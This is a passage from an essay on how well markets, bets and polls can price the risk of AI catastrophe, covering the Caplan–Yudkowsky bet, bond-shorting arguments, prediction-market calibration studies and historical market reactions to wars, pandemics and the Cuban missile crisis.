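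Chow and colleagues suggest that people could instead borrow to fund work on AI safety, where the thousandth dollar might do nearly as much good as the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, said people worried about AI should wait to do this until expected timelines were much shorter, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to do with the money. Ordinary loans don't suit this purpose well, because lenders often require collateral and want monthly repayments, so the borrower pays back much of the money before the date she is worried about.

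People can act on a belief by borrowing, but this has very little effect on prices. If a million people each borrowed $16,700, they would raise about $17 billion. Chow and colleagues put the value of privately held US government bonds at about $17 trillion, a thousand times as much.

### Getting paid first

A skeptic can also pay the pessimist in advance and get the money back, with a profit, if the world survives. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

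Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists the terms. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though it's hard to see how he would collect. Each man's heirs can inherit his side of the bet.

Caplan regards his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the yearly return that turns $100 into $200 over 13 years. Suppose both could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, which would turn $100 into $129. If they care only about their average winnings, Caplan should accept the bet if he thinks the chance of survival is above 129/200, or about 65%, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it's lower. The bet would then show that Caplan put the chance of extinction below about 35% and Yudkowsky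 put it above.

The bet can't prove even this much. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets. The request was half a joke, but it suggests that Yudkowsky wasn't trying to maximize his winnings. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation should turn the bet down, however worried he was.

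In 2026, Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030. The real interest rate on this loan is at least 19% a year. By the same arithmetic, Colburn would need to think the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 46%. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years between the two bets.

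A lack of trust probably limits these bets more than a shortage of pessimists does. The skeptic has to trust that someone who expected to be dead will have saved enough money to pay. Collateral is the usual solution, but if Colburn had to set aside $500 to receive $250, he would have less to spend before 2030 than if he had never bet. A prepaid bet is therefore useful to the pessimist only if it is largely unsecured, which makes it hard for an exchange to offer one to strangers.

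Bets on AI are much easier to arrange when both sides expect to be around afterwards. In August 2026, three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His side breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, or about 25% if they have a risk aversion of 2 and expect to be 15% richer when they win. Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for good or ill, by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it's plausible that the conditions have been met (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

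### Selling once other people get worried

A pessimist could also make money before a disaster if other people became worried in time. Chow and colleagues argue that fear of extinction would raise interest rates, because people would save less. When rates rise, the prices of existing bonds fall. A trader can profit by selling short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. By Chow and colleagues' rule of thumb, a fund of long-term inflation-protected government bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points.

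When Chow and colleagues published this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky objected in two comments. He agreed that someone who knew the world would end in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement. But he argued that that doesn't mean she should expect to profit from shorting bonds, because she gets paid only if other people come to agree with her while there's still time to spend the money.

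Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine being one of the 0.1% of bond traders who know about sudden AI takeover. Even if alarming new AI systems convinced some other traders, those traders would still expect ordinary people to save as before, so they wouldn't expect interest rates to rise. For each trader, "If you're right, you're dead and not paid," and being wrong means embarrassment and possibly dismissal. He imagines the best-informed traders making no trades and taking their vacation early to spend the last week with their families.

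He concludes that bond prices can show only what investors expect other investors to believe in a few years. He thinks an asteroid would be different because everyone could agree in advance that it was coming. But as noted earlier, people can read the same reports about AI systems and draw opposite conclusions.

Trevor Chow, replying for the three of them under the name tmychow, said that every trade depends on the price eventually moving to the right level, so the objection "proves too much" and would be a reason never to bet against a wrong price. In his view, critics would have to explain why AI was different, especially in government bond markets, which are among the best-functioning in the world. He added that many investors were already thinking about advanced AI.

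Chow is right that informed traders always need the mispricing to be corrected somehow, but that doesn't always require other people to change their minds. Somebody who buys an underpriced contract on a hurricane gets paid when the hurricane arrives, even if no other trader expected it. A short seller of government bonds who expects extinction does need other traders to become worried beforehand. Otherwise the government repays the bonds in full, or everyone dies and she can't collect.

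If AI made the economy grow extremely fast, however, people would see the growth and save less, and rates would rise while everybody was still alive to trade. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much weaker against a bet on fast growth, or on a disaster that unfolds over several years. Chow and colleagues had already conceded in their original post that the trade might never pay if AI killed everyone overnight, though they thought that refusing to trade for this reason also required a lot of skepticism about markets.

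The profit from such a bet depends heavily on how much warning people get before a disaster. As a rough example, suppose a trader sells $100 of long-term bonds short for up to ten years, at a cost of $2 a year. If people become alarmed before a disaster, she makes $60, minus about $10 in costs by then. If there is no disaster and no alarm, she loses $20. The example leaves out her loss if everyone dies without warning, because she would not live long enough for it to affect her much.

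If she thinks there's a 30% chance of disaster within the decade, and that a warning would always come first, she expects to gain:

0.3 × $50 − 0.7 × $20 = $1

If she thinks a warning would come only two-thirds of the time, she expects to lose $4. To break even, she needs to be about 93% sure of a warning if the risk is 30%, but only 40% sure if the risk is 50%. So the trade can make sense for somebody who shares Yudkowsky's fears about extinction but not his view that hardly anyone would see it coming.

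The same trade would pay just as well if the alarm were false. A trader would get rich by correctly predicting a panic over a harmless AI system but not by correctly predicting a sudden takeover, so these profits are a poor guide to who understands the risk. Yudkowsky also doubts that anybody can reliably predict how rates would respond to a panic. He points to the Covid pandemic, when knowing about the virus early was not enough to forecast bond prices over the next two years.

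### A good hedge that loses money for ten years

A contract on an AI-caused financial crash can pay off, because people would be alive to collect. But holding the contract until it pays can be very difficult.

Suppose a fund manager has $100 million and correctly thinks there's a 4% chance of such a crash each year. A yearly contract costs 2 cents. She spends 2% of the fund on contracts every year, which is almost exactly the bet a trader with logarithmic utility would choose. In the first year, she spends $2 million on contracts with an expected payout of $4 million.

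There's a 66% chance that no crash happens in ten years, in which case the fund would be 18% smaller than if she had never bought a contract. If the crash came in the eleventh year, the payment would nearly double what was left. The fund would then be 62% larger than it would have been without the hedge, before counting the crash's damage to its other investments.

Her clients may not wait that long. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that correcting wrong prices usually takes capital and involves risk, and that a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money. Clients who can't judge a specialist's reasoning look at her results instead, and withdraw their money if she seems to be losing it. If a tenth of the clients left each year, she would have about $28 million after ten quiet years. She would then spend only $570,000 a year on contracts,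 so her correct belief would have much less effect on the price.

The clients would be overreacting. Suppose one of them initially thought the manager's 4% and the market's 2% were equally likely to be right. After ten quiet years, he should still think there's a 45% chance that she was right.

Shleifer and Vishny also argue that arbitrage can become ineffective just when prices are furthest from their proper level. If the manager had bought ten-year contracts and their price halved because other traders became complacent, the contracts would be a better bargain than before. But her fund would show a large loss, and she might have to sell contracts to pay departing clients, which would push the price down further. Some funds stop clients from withdrawing for a year or more, but a catastrophe with a 4% chance of happening each year takes 25 years to occur on average.

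A bet on an AI catastrophe pays off only if the seller can still pay when the catastrophe comes. If an investor bought crash insurance from banks, an AI-caused financial crash might bankrupt the banks. If she thought a crash was 4% likely and expected to recover only half of what the banks owed her, a contract promising $1 in a crash would be worth 2 cents to her, and she would have no reason to pay more. A low price for disaster insurance may therefore mean that buyers doubt the sellers could pay, rather than that they think disaster is unlikely.

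An exchange can solve this by making sellers deposit the full amount they might owe, but that discourages them from selling. Somebody who sells a Yes contract for 2 cents has to lock up another 98 cents for a year, for a return of about 2%. If the exchange pays no interest on deposits and government bills pay 4%, she would earn more from the bills, even if she knew the crash was impossible. She would need a price of nearly 4 cents to match them. So a contract on a disaster that could never happen might still trade at a few cents, because anyone who sold it for less would earn more from bills.

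Pessimists face a different obstacle in the share market, where selling short can be difficult. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller argued that prices then reflect the views of optimists, because people who think a share is overpriced can do little except not own it. Suppose half of investors think an AI company's shares are worth $150, and the other half think they're worth $50 because a disaster could ruin the company. If nobody can sell short and the optimists have enough money to own all the shares, the price could be close to $150. On a prediction market, pessimists and skeptics can each buy their side of the contract, and government bonds are fairly easy to sell short. But investors can hardly ever sell short the shares of a privately held AI company, so those who fear that its products will cause a disaster have almost no influence on its valuation.

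## How accurate are markets that get frequent feedback?

Markets on football, elections and tomorrow's temperature avoid most of the obstacles to betting on a catastrophe. Their contracts usually settle within days or months, both sides expect to be able to collect if they win, and another bet of the same kind soon follows. Trading should therefore be more likely to move money toward better forecasters in these markets than in others.

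*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) simulates such a market. Its traders follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. A trader who thinks an event has probability p, and can buy at price q, stakes (p − q)/(1 − q) of her money. If she believes 30% and the price is 21 cents, she stakes about 11%. A trader with logarithmic utility would stake the same amount, so the price is again the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

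The simulation gave 100 traders equal money and random, fixed beliefs about the probability of an event. The event had a 50% chance in every round. In one run it happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those who put its chance at about two-thirds. Over 150 rounds the price followed the event's observed frequency almost exactly, although no individual trader had learned anything. If the event had never happened in those 150 rounds, a large market of this kind would have priced it at about 0.7 cents, whether the true risk was one in 200 or one in a billion.

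Real gamblers often stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that staking a fifth of the recommended amount is equivalent to staking the full amount on a belief that gives 80% weight to the market price and 20% to the trader's own estimate. When all 100 traders staked a fifth, the price never settled. It followed an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it, which is in effect an average over about 25 rounds. Relying on recent rounds helps if the risk is changing, but 25 rounds would usually contain no example of an event that happens once in a hundred rounds.

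### What a 10-cent price has meant

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) collected 313,972 prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts, all from the last ten days before closing. Prices were a fairly good guide to outcomes and became more accurate each day as closing approached. But buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2% of the time.

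Researchers have found the same pattern, called the favorite-longshot bias, at racetracks since the 1940s. More trading doesn't seem to remove it. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by the amount traded, the bias appeared in every group and was only slightly worse in the least traded one. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, so traders may be starting to correct it.

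Polymarket's record is harder to interpret because the results depend on how contracts are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. Long shots, meaning contracts bought below 10 cents, lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. They lost 6.3 cents if every contract counts equally, but gained 4.1 cents if related contracts are grouped into events and every event counts equally. Grouping changes the result because one event can contain dozens of contracts, such as one for each possible winner of an election, and long shots had worse returns in events with many contracts. Long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports.

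Accuracy depends on the time left until settlement as well as the topic. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, the study of 353 million trades on both exchanges, measures the distortion in prices with a number called a slope. Converting a price to odds and raising the odds to the power of the slope gives the corrected odds. A slope of 1 means prices need no correction, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. The average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month ahead. The table applies the slopes for four topics to a contract priced at 10 cents.

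| Topic | Last hour | 1–2 days ahead | More than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Sports | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Finance | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Weather | 18% | 11% | 5% |

These figures are rough, because the full correction has a second term and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise. Bürgi and colleagues, who count each contract at most once a day, find the ordinary long-shot bias in weather contracts, whereas the table shows 10-cent weather contracts paying out too often at short range. In both studies, the same price can correspond to quite different probabilities.

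Prices do not always become more accurate as a contract nears expiry. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on sports and found that prices closely matched how often outcomes occurred in the middle of a contract's life, but differed sharply from those frequencies near expiry. She also found that parlays, which pay only if several separate results all happen, cost more than the individual prices implied, and that the gap grew with the number of results. Many AI catastrophe scenarios also require several things to all go wrong.

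These studies provide the least evidence about prices below 5 cents, where disaster contracts usually trade. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves such prices out. Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand risk costs at least ten times its expected payout. Overall accuracy scores also reveal little about these low prices. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 settled markets, reports a Brier score of 0.025. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. A market that priced every 1% risk at 2 cents would overstate the risk by a factor of two, but its average score would worsen by only 0.0001.

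### Who ends up with the money

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. Gómez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earned profits persistently. These accounts' trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The other accounts did most of the trading but didn't make prices more accurate, and their losses funded the 3%'s profits. The 3% also tend to be the first to react to new information, according to The Jerusalem Post.

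This is good evidence that better forecasters gain money in a real market. Lucky ones do too, as Crane and Strumpf point out about Kalshi's 2024 election contracts. Someone who paid 90 cents for a Trump contract when 60 cents was a fair price still made 10 cents when Trump won.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more cautious about skill. The top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits, but good months only modestly predicted further good months, and they suspect that even this may come from which traders remained in the sample. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Some of the winners' profit may therefore be a fee that impatient traders pay to trade immediately, which patient traders could earn without being better forecasters.

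In theory, bad forecasters eventually run out of money, but in practice they can replace their losses from their salaries. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost about $140. That is roughly $1,200 a year, which many people could afford to lose for the rest of their lives. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long-shot buyers come back. The tenth of accounts that had most strongly favored long shots in the past made 26.6% of the next month's low-price purchases, and they lost money at about the same rate as other long-shot buyers.

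Prices on these exchanges are probably accurate more because skilled traders keep participating than because wealth slowly shifts to those traders until they dominate the market. Skilled traders participate because others keep losing money to them and because frequent settlement lets them find out that they are skilled. A contract on an unprecedented disaster gives them much less money to win and much less feedback on their skill.

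Larger bets don't reliably come from better forecasters. In Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true frequencies than prices in single-contract trades (slopes of 1.74 and 1.19, respectively). This result did not hold on Polymarket. Bürgi and colleagues also found the most bias among contracts with the largest average trades.

### Twenty years of bets on the temperature

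A market can also track a slow change if it settles often enough. Weather futures are contracts whose payment depends on how warm or cold a place turns out to be. In *Market expectations of a warming climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2021) compared the prices of these contracts with climate models and weather-station records for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020.

Prices responded to two-week forecasts, but they also followed the long-term warming trend. Across places and times of year, price trends matched the climate models better than they matched trends at the weather stations. The one exception was February in the northeastern United States, where traders allowed for cooling caused by the polar vortex, a mass of cold air around the pole. The older models didn't include this effect because scientists had discovered it too recently.

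A trader who ignored the warming would have lost money fairly quickly. Suppose a city's average temperature for a given month has risen by 1°F, and normally varies by about 4°F from year to year. A trader who still expects the old average has a relative entropy of ½ × (1/4)², or 0.031, per settled contract, about the same as Bob's when he thought a 30% chance was 20%. An accurate rival would need about 140 settlements to go from a tenth of the money to nine-tenths. With monthly contracts on eight cities, that could take as little as a year and a half, or somewhat longer because neighboring cities tend to be warm or cold together.

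However, traders who follow models more closely than recent temperatures have probably learned from scientists rather than from their own losses. Traders who ignored the models would have lost money, but nobody needed those losses to learn that the climate was warming. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* also points out that the prices came from only 10 to 30 days before settlement. They show what traders expected over the next month, but are weak evidence of whether investors believe forecasts for 2050.

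### Two cents for five years

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, tested longer horizons with 1,787 markets on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. For political events, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The gap between prices and how often events happened was larger more than 100 days before settlement.

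They attribute this to the cost of tying up money. For example, a contract might trade at 2 cents and pay $1 if an AI disaster happens within five years, while government bonds pay 4% a year. A dollar invested in bonds would grow to $1.22 over that time.

The buyer pays 2 cents, which would have grown to 2.43 cents in bonds, so waiting costs her less than half a cent. She breaks even if the chance of disaster is 2.43%.

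As in the earlier one-year example, the seller has a bigger problem because she puts up 98 cents. In bonds, that would have grown to $1.19 over five years, but she gets only $1 if the disaster doesn't happen. Even if she is certain it won't, she would need to sell at 17.8 cents or more to match the bonds.

Nobody who puts the chance anywhere between zero and 2.43% has a reason to trade this contract at 2 cents.

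Exchanges can fix most of this by paying interest on open bets. In March 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year, including on the seller's collateral, and Polymarket was paying 4% on positions in certain markets. The table shows the lowest price at which a seller earns as much as she would from 4% bonds, if she is certain the event won't happen.

| Time to settlement | No interest on collateral | 3.5% interest on collateral |
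|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents | 4.7 cents |

Missing out on even half a percentage point of interest makes a 2-cent, five-year contract not worth selling. Both exchanges can also change their rates at any time, so a seller can't count on them for five years.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, argues that the problem is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for long contracts to have settled, so Maresca ran 400 simulated markets with AI language models as the traders. Moving settlement from four days to two years away increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas an extended version of the standard theory predicted about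 6 points for events with a 5% or 95% chance. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

The effect on participation is probably the more important result for rare risks. An extra error of 0.72 points is minor for a contract at 50 cents but large for one at 2 cents. When few people trade, mistakes also last longer. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that random trades on Manifold, where people bet play money, moved prices for weeks, and moved them more in markets with fewer traders.

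Tied-up money can't fully explain why long shots are overpriced. Ten days of interest on 95 cents is a tenth of a cent, yet Bürgi and colleagues found a large bias within ten days of closing. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on long shots were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets sellers share collateral between contracts. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that people who post offers are slightly too optimistic about their own bets, and fees then take a larger share of the price on cheap contracts. A buyer of a hundred 5-cent contracts on Kalshi pays $5 for them and 34 cents in fees.

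Page and Clemen's theory also fails for far-off contracts priced near $0 or $1. It predicts that these contracts should hardly trade, but people did trade them, at prices that seemed fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may enjoy gambling or want to send the public a message through the price. A 2-cent contract on an AI disaster in the 2030s seems likely to attract both kinds of people.

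### Weighting people by their record instead of their money

In the simulated Kelly market, a trader's wealth is her starting money multiplied by a factor that depends only on how well she has forecast compared with the market. Wealth would measure only track record if everybody started with the same amount and nobody added or withdrew money. But on Polymarket, the top 1% of accounts supply 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which warns that people who risk money don't necessarily have better information.

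A poll can give everyone equal weight at first and then adjust the weights by their results. Suppose again that the true chance of an event is 30%, that Ann believes 30% and Bob believes 20%, and that Bob starts with nine times as much money. After 50 settled questions, Ann's weight relative to Bob's has typically grown about fourfold. The poll would then forecast 28%, while the market price would be 23 cents.

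*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) made the most direct comparison of the two. Before each trade on a geopolitical event, participants had to report how likely they thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the same people produced both a price and a poll. When the researchers used previously validated algorithms to combine the reports, the poll was at least as accurate as the market. But market prices beat the unweighted average of people's answers in a large forecasting tournament cited in *Crowds Believe in You*.

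Polls also avoid the problem of the 2-cent contract, because a forecaster who says 0.1% doesn't have to lock up 98 cents for five years. But polls need settled questions as much as markets do. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) shows that no weighting scheme can guarantee a better forecast than a simple average, because we don't know the right weights exactly and have to estimate them from past judgments.

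## How have markets priced disasters with little or no precedent?

Temperature contracts settle every month, but a city can go a century between severe hurricanes. Insurers still have to price hurricane risk every year. Many pass on part of the risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or by issuing catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

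Prices for protection against natural disasters are easier to check than most, because specialist firms simulate thousands of years of storms and earthquakes to estimate the average loss on each contract. In a 2001 study, the economist Kenneth Froot found that premiums were high relative to expected losses, and that most insurers bought little protection against the largest disasters, even though in theory that protection is the most valuable. Froot and Paul O'Connell studied American reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994 and found that prices were furthest above fair value after a large disaster.

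Reinsurers may charge more after a disaster because it taught them that the risk was higher than they had thought. Froot and O'Connell put more weight on a shortage of money. Paying claims uses up reinsurers' capital, and raising more is expensive, so they charge more for a while. Suppose a contract with an average loss of 2% a year costs 5% before a hurricane and 8% after it. A shortage of capital could cause that increase even if nobody has changed their estimate of the risk.

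The federal government sets the price of flood insurance for American homeowners and doesn't raise it after a flood, so beliefs about flood risk show up in how many people buy insurance rather than in the price. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied 643 large floods over 18 years. Insurance coverage in a flooded community rose by up to 9%, then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable.

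Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood gave residents very little new information. Gallagher simulated homeowners who applied Bayes' rule to the full fifty-year record, and their simulated beliefs did not match the pattern of insurance purchases. A model in which homeowners give recent floods more weight fit much better. Homeowners may forget past floods, or those who remember them may move away. Coverage fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

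People also bought flood insurance after floods they had only seen on television. In places that stayed dry but shared a local TV market with a flooded community, insurance coverage rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community, whether or not the two had similar flood histories.

Some of the learning lasts. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that the rise in flood insurance coverage after one large flood vanished within three years inside the official high-risk zone but persisted just outside it. The flood may have taught people outside the zone about a risk that people inside had already been told about.

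### Bond prices before two world wars

By 1914, Europe had seen many wars, but none since Napoleon's defeat a century earlier had been on the scale of the First World War. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) collects government bond yields from the weeks before the war began. A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so yields rise when investors sell and prices fall.

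| Government | June 26 | July 24 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Nearly four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, only Austrian bond yields had risen much. British government bonds then lost about 6% of their value in a week. Vienna's stock exchange closed on July 27, and London's and New York's closed on July 31. London's stayed closed until January, so nobody knows how far prices would have fallen in open trading. Isolated trades suggest that by the end of the year British bonds were down 9.3% and Austrian bonds 23%.

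Ferguson thinks the bond market is evidence against the view of many historians that the First World War resulted from decades of escalating crises. He argues that London's investors were among the best-informed people in the world, so if they didn't see the war coming, it probably wasn't very likely beforehand.

The same prices also fit the view that investors had grown complacent. According to Ferguson's *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006), political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* looks for a more rational explanation of why investors demanded so little extra return from risky borrowers before the war. Improvements in the borrowers' economies explain an important part of this, but another important part remains unexplained. Better protection for creditors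 may account for some of it. Fama's joint-hypothesis problem also applies here, because nobody can tell whether the yields were wrong without knowing what a well-informed investor should have believed in June 1914.

Investors reacted much sooner to the threat of the Second World War than to that of the First. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to fall in 1935. Money was leaving London more than eighteen months before war broke out in 1939.

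Investors who foresaw the Second World War did not necessarily know how it would affect their investments. Between September 1939 and May 1945, British shares rose 63%, while American shares rose 6% measured in pounds. Investors going by the First World War would have bought American shares, which had done far better than British ones in that war. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a comment published with Ferguson's paper, offers a partial explanation: British prices had already fallen in anticipation of the war, while Americans may have underestimated the chance that their country would join it.

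Two other economists at the same discussion doubted that such cases can show much. William Nordhaus objected that Ferguson had looked only at major wars, and said a fair test would include the many border incidents and rumors of war that did not lead to war. Hélène Rey pointed out that some of the supposed warning signs were present in 2008. Oil futures prices had tripled since March 2003 and copper futures prices had risen fivefold, mostly for reasons unrelated to war.

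The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* describes a 1988 study by David Cutler, James Poterba and Larry Summers of almost five decades of such events, from Pearl Harbor to Chernobyl. American shares moved by about 1.5% on the average event day, compared with about 0.6% on an average day. This sample is broader, but it still consists of events that became famous.

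### Falling house prices and a pandemic

By 2006, the last large nationwide fall in American house prices had been in the 1930s. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities whose value depended on prices not falling like that again, and some of their analysts had worked out what would happen if they did. According to a 2008 study by the economist Kristopher Gerardi and three colleagues, Lehman Brothers analysts estimated in August 2005 that a group of risky mortgages would lose about 17% of their value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They called this the "meltdown" scenario and gave it a 5% chance.

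House prices then fell by more than a quarter, which was worse than even the analysts' worst case. That doesn't prove that 5% was a bad forecast. The analysts understood fairly well how a fall in house prices would damage the securities, but they lacked a way to judge how likely the fall was.

Prices of subprime mortgage securities fell in stages as bad news arrived. House prices peaked in 2006. An index of the riskier subprime securities dropped sharply in early 2007 as defaults rose, while the index for those rated AAA stayed near face value until that summer. Michael Burry, a fund manager who had been buying insurance against these securities since 2005, had to block client withdrawals before his bet paid off.

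Eichengreen attributes this kind of mistake to "disaster myopia," an idea Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring developed in the 1980s to explain bank lending. The longer it has been since the last disaster, the less weight lenders give to the chance of another. If some lenders ignore the risk and lend cheaply, careful lenders lose customers and come under pressure to do the same. Competition in a quiet period can therefore push prices away from the careful lenders' estimate, much as quiet years moved money from Ann to Bob.

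The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that mortgage securities originally rated AAA, the safest rating, had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. For many of these securities, prices in 2006 were closer to the eventual outcome than prices during the panic of 2009.

Pandemics had more recent precedents, and in 2020 investors had public warnings. China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on January 23, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. American shares still reached a record high on February 19. That day the VIX, an index based on the price of options that insure against swings in share prices, stood at about 14, which is normal for a calm month and suggests that option traders were no more worried than other investors.

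Over the following weekend, Italy reported a serious outbreak. American shares fell more than 3% that Monday, and by March 23 they were 34% below their peak. The VIX reached 83.

Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found in a 2020 study that investors were already reacting to the coronavirus in late January, when stocks of companies with business in China began to do worse than others. Once the virus reached Europe and the United States, stocks of companies with a lot of debt and little cash did worst. Investors had apparently first priced in a Chinese epidemic, like SARS in 2003, and only later a global one.

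In mid-February 2020, someone who thought there was even a 20% chance of a 34% fall in share prices should have wanted to pay about 7% less for shares, but there is no sign of a discount that large. Defenders of the market can point out that SARS had faded away, that COVID-19 might have done the same, and that shares were back at a record by August.

### Shares during the Cuban missile crisis

There had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers when President Kennedy announced, on the evening of October 22, 1962, that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) notes that the S&P 500 was flat over the thirteen days of the crisis and suggests that the history books may have exaggerated the danger.

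The Dow Jones index looks flat over the Cuban Missile Crisis because it fell and then recovered. Eichengreen points out that it lost 1.85% on October 22, 1962, on rumors before Kennedy's speech, and another 2% the next day. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) found that the October 23 fall was statistically significant but smaller than some earlier that year. Looking only at the worst 1% of daily returns, it found that rising uncertainty in the United States had pushed down shares there and in Canada and Mexico.

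Ferguson gives several reasons for the small reaction. The public didn't know that American bombers had gone on their highest alert of the Cold War. Not even Kennedy knew that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Governments also restricted the movement of money between countries. But he thinks the main reason was that investors couldn't calculate the consequences of a nuclear war and had no use for a hedge against it. *The Economist* wrote that week that "no considered view is possible."

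Rey objects that people who really thought the world might end would have spent their savings. Chow and colleagues do mention a small set of studies in which people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but they found essentially no research on whether interest rates have ever reflected a risk of extinction.

*No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021) compares how companies in different cities fared during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Officials and the public expected Soviet missiles to hit the largest cities, so companies based there had more to lose. On the day after Kennedy's speech, the market fell 2.63%, and companies headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas fell 0.73 percentage points more than the rest. Among larger companies, the gap was 0.99 points. The gap shrank as the crisis ended, and one of that size rarely appeared when Finer assigned companies to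 cities at random.

So investors did distinguish between more and less exposed companies. It's harder to say whether the overall fall was large enough. Finer estimates from opinion surveys and earlier crises that a crisis of this kind had a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. If a war would have halved the value of shares, an investor who didn't mind risk should have marked them down by 4.5%.

But most Americans put their chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50% or less. An investor who cared only about futures in which she survived would ignore half of the possible wars, and should have marked shares down by only about 2.4%, close to what happened. With a risk aversion of 2, she should have marked them down by about 8%. Finer's more elaborate model leads to a similar conclusion. Either investors underreacted, or they disliked risk less than economists usually assume, or the surveys don't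 reflect what investors believed.

Investors have made similar distinctions after other disasters. Burdekin and Siklos describe studies finding that, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies with nuclear plants lost far more value than those without. After Chernobyl, shares fell significantly in Sweden and the Netherlands, where the danger from fallout was greater, but not in Italy or the United States. Comparing companies is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, because an investor only has to know which companies would be hurt.

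### Challenger and lithium

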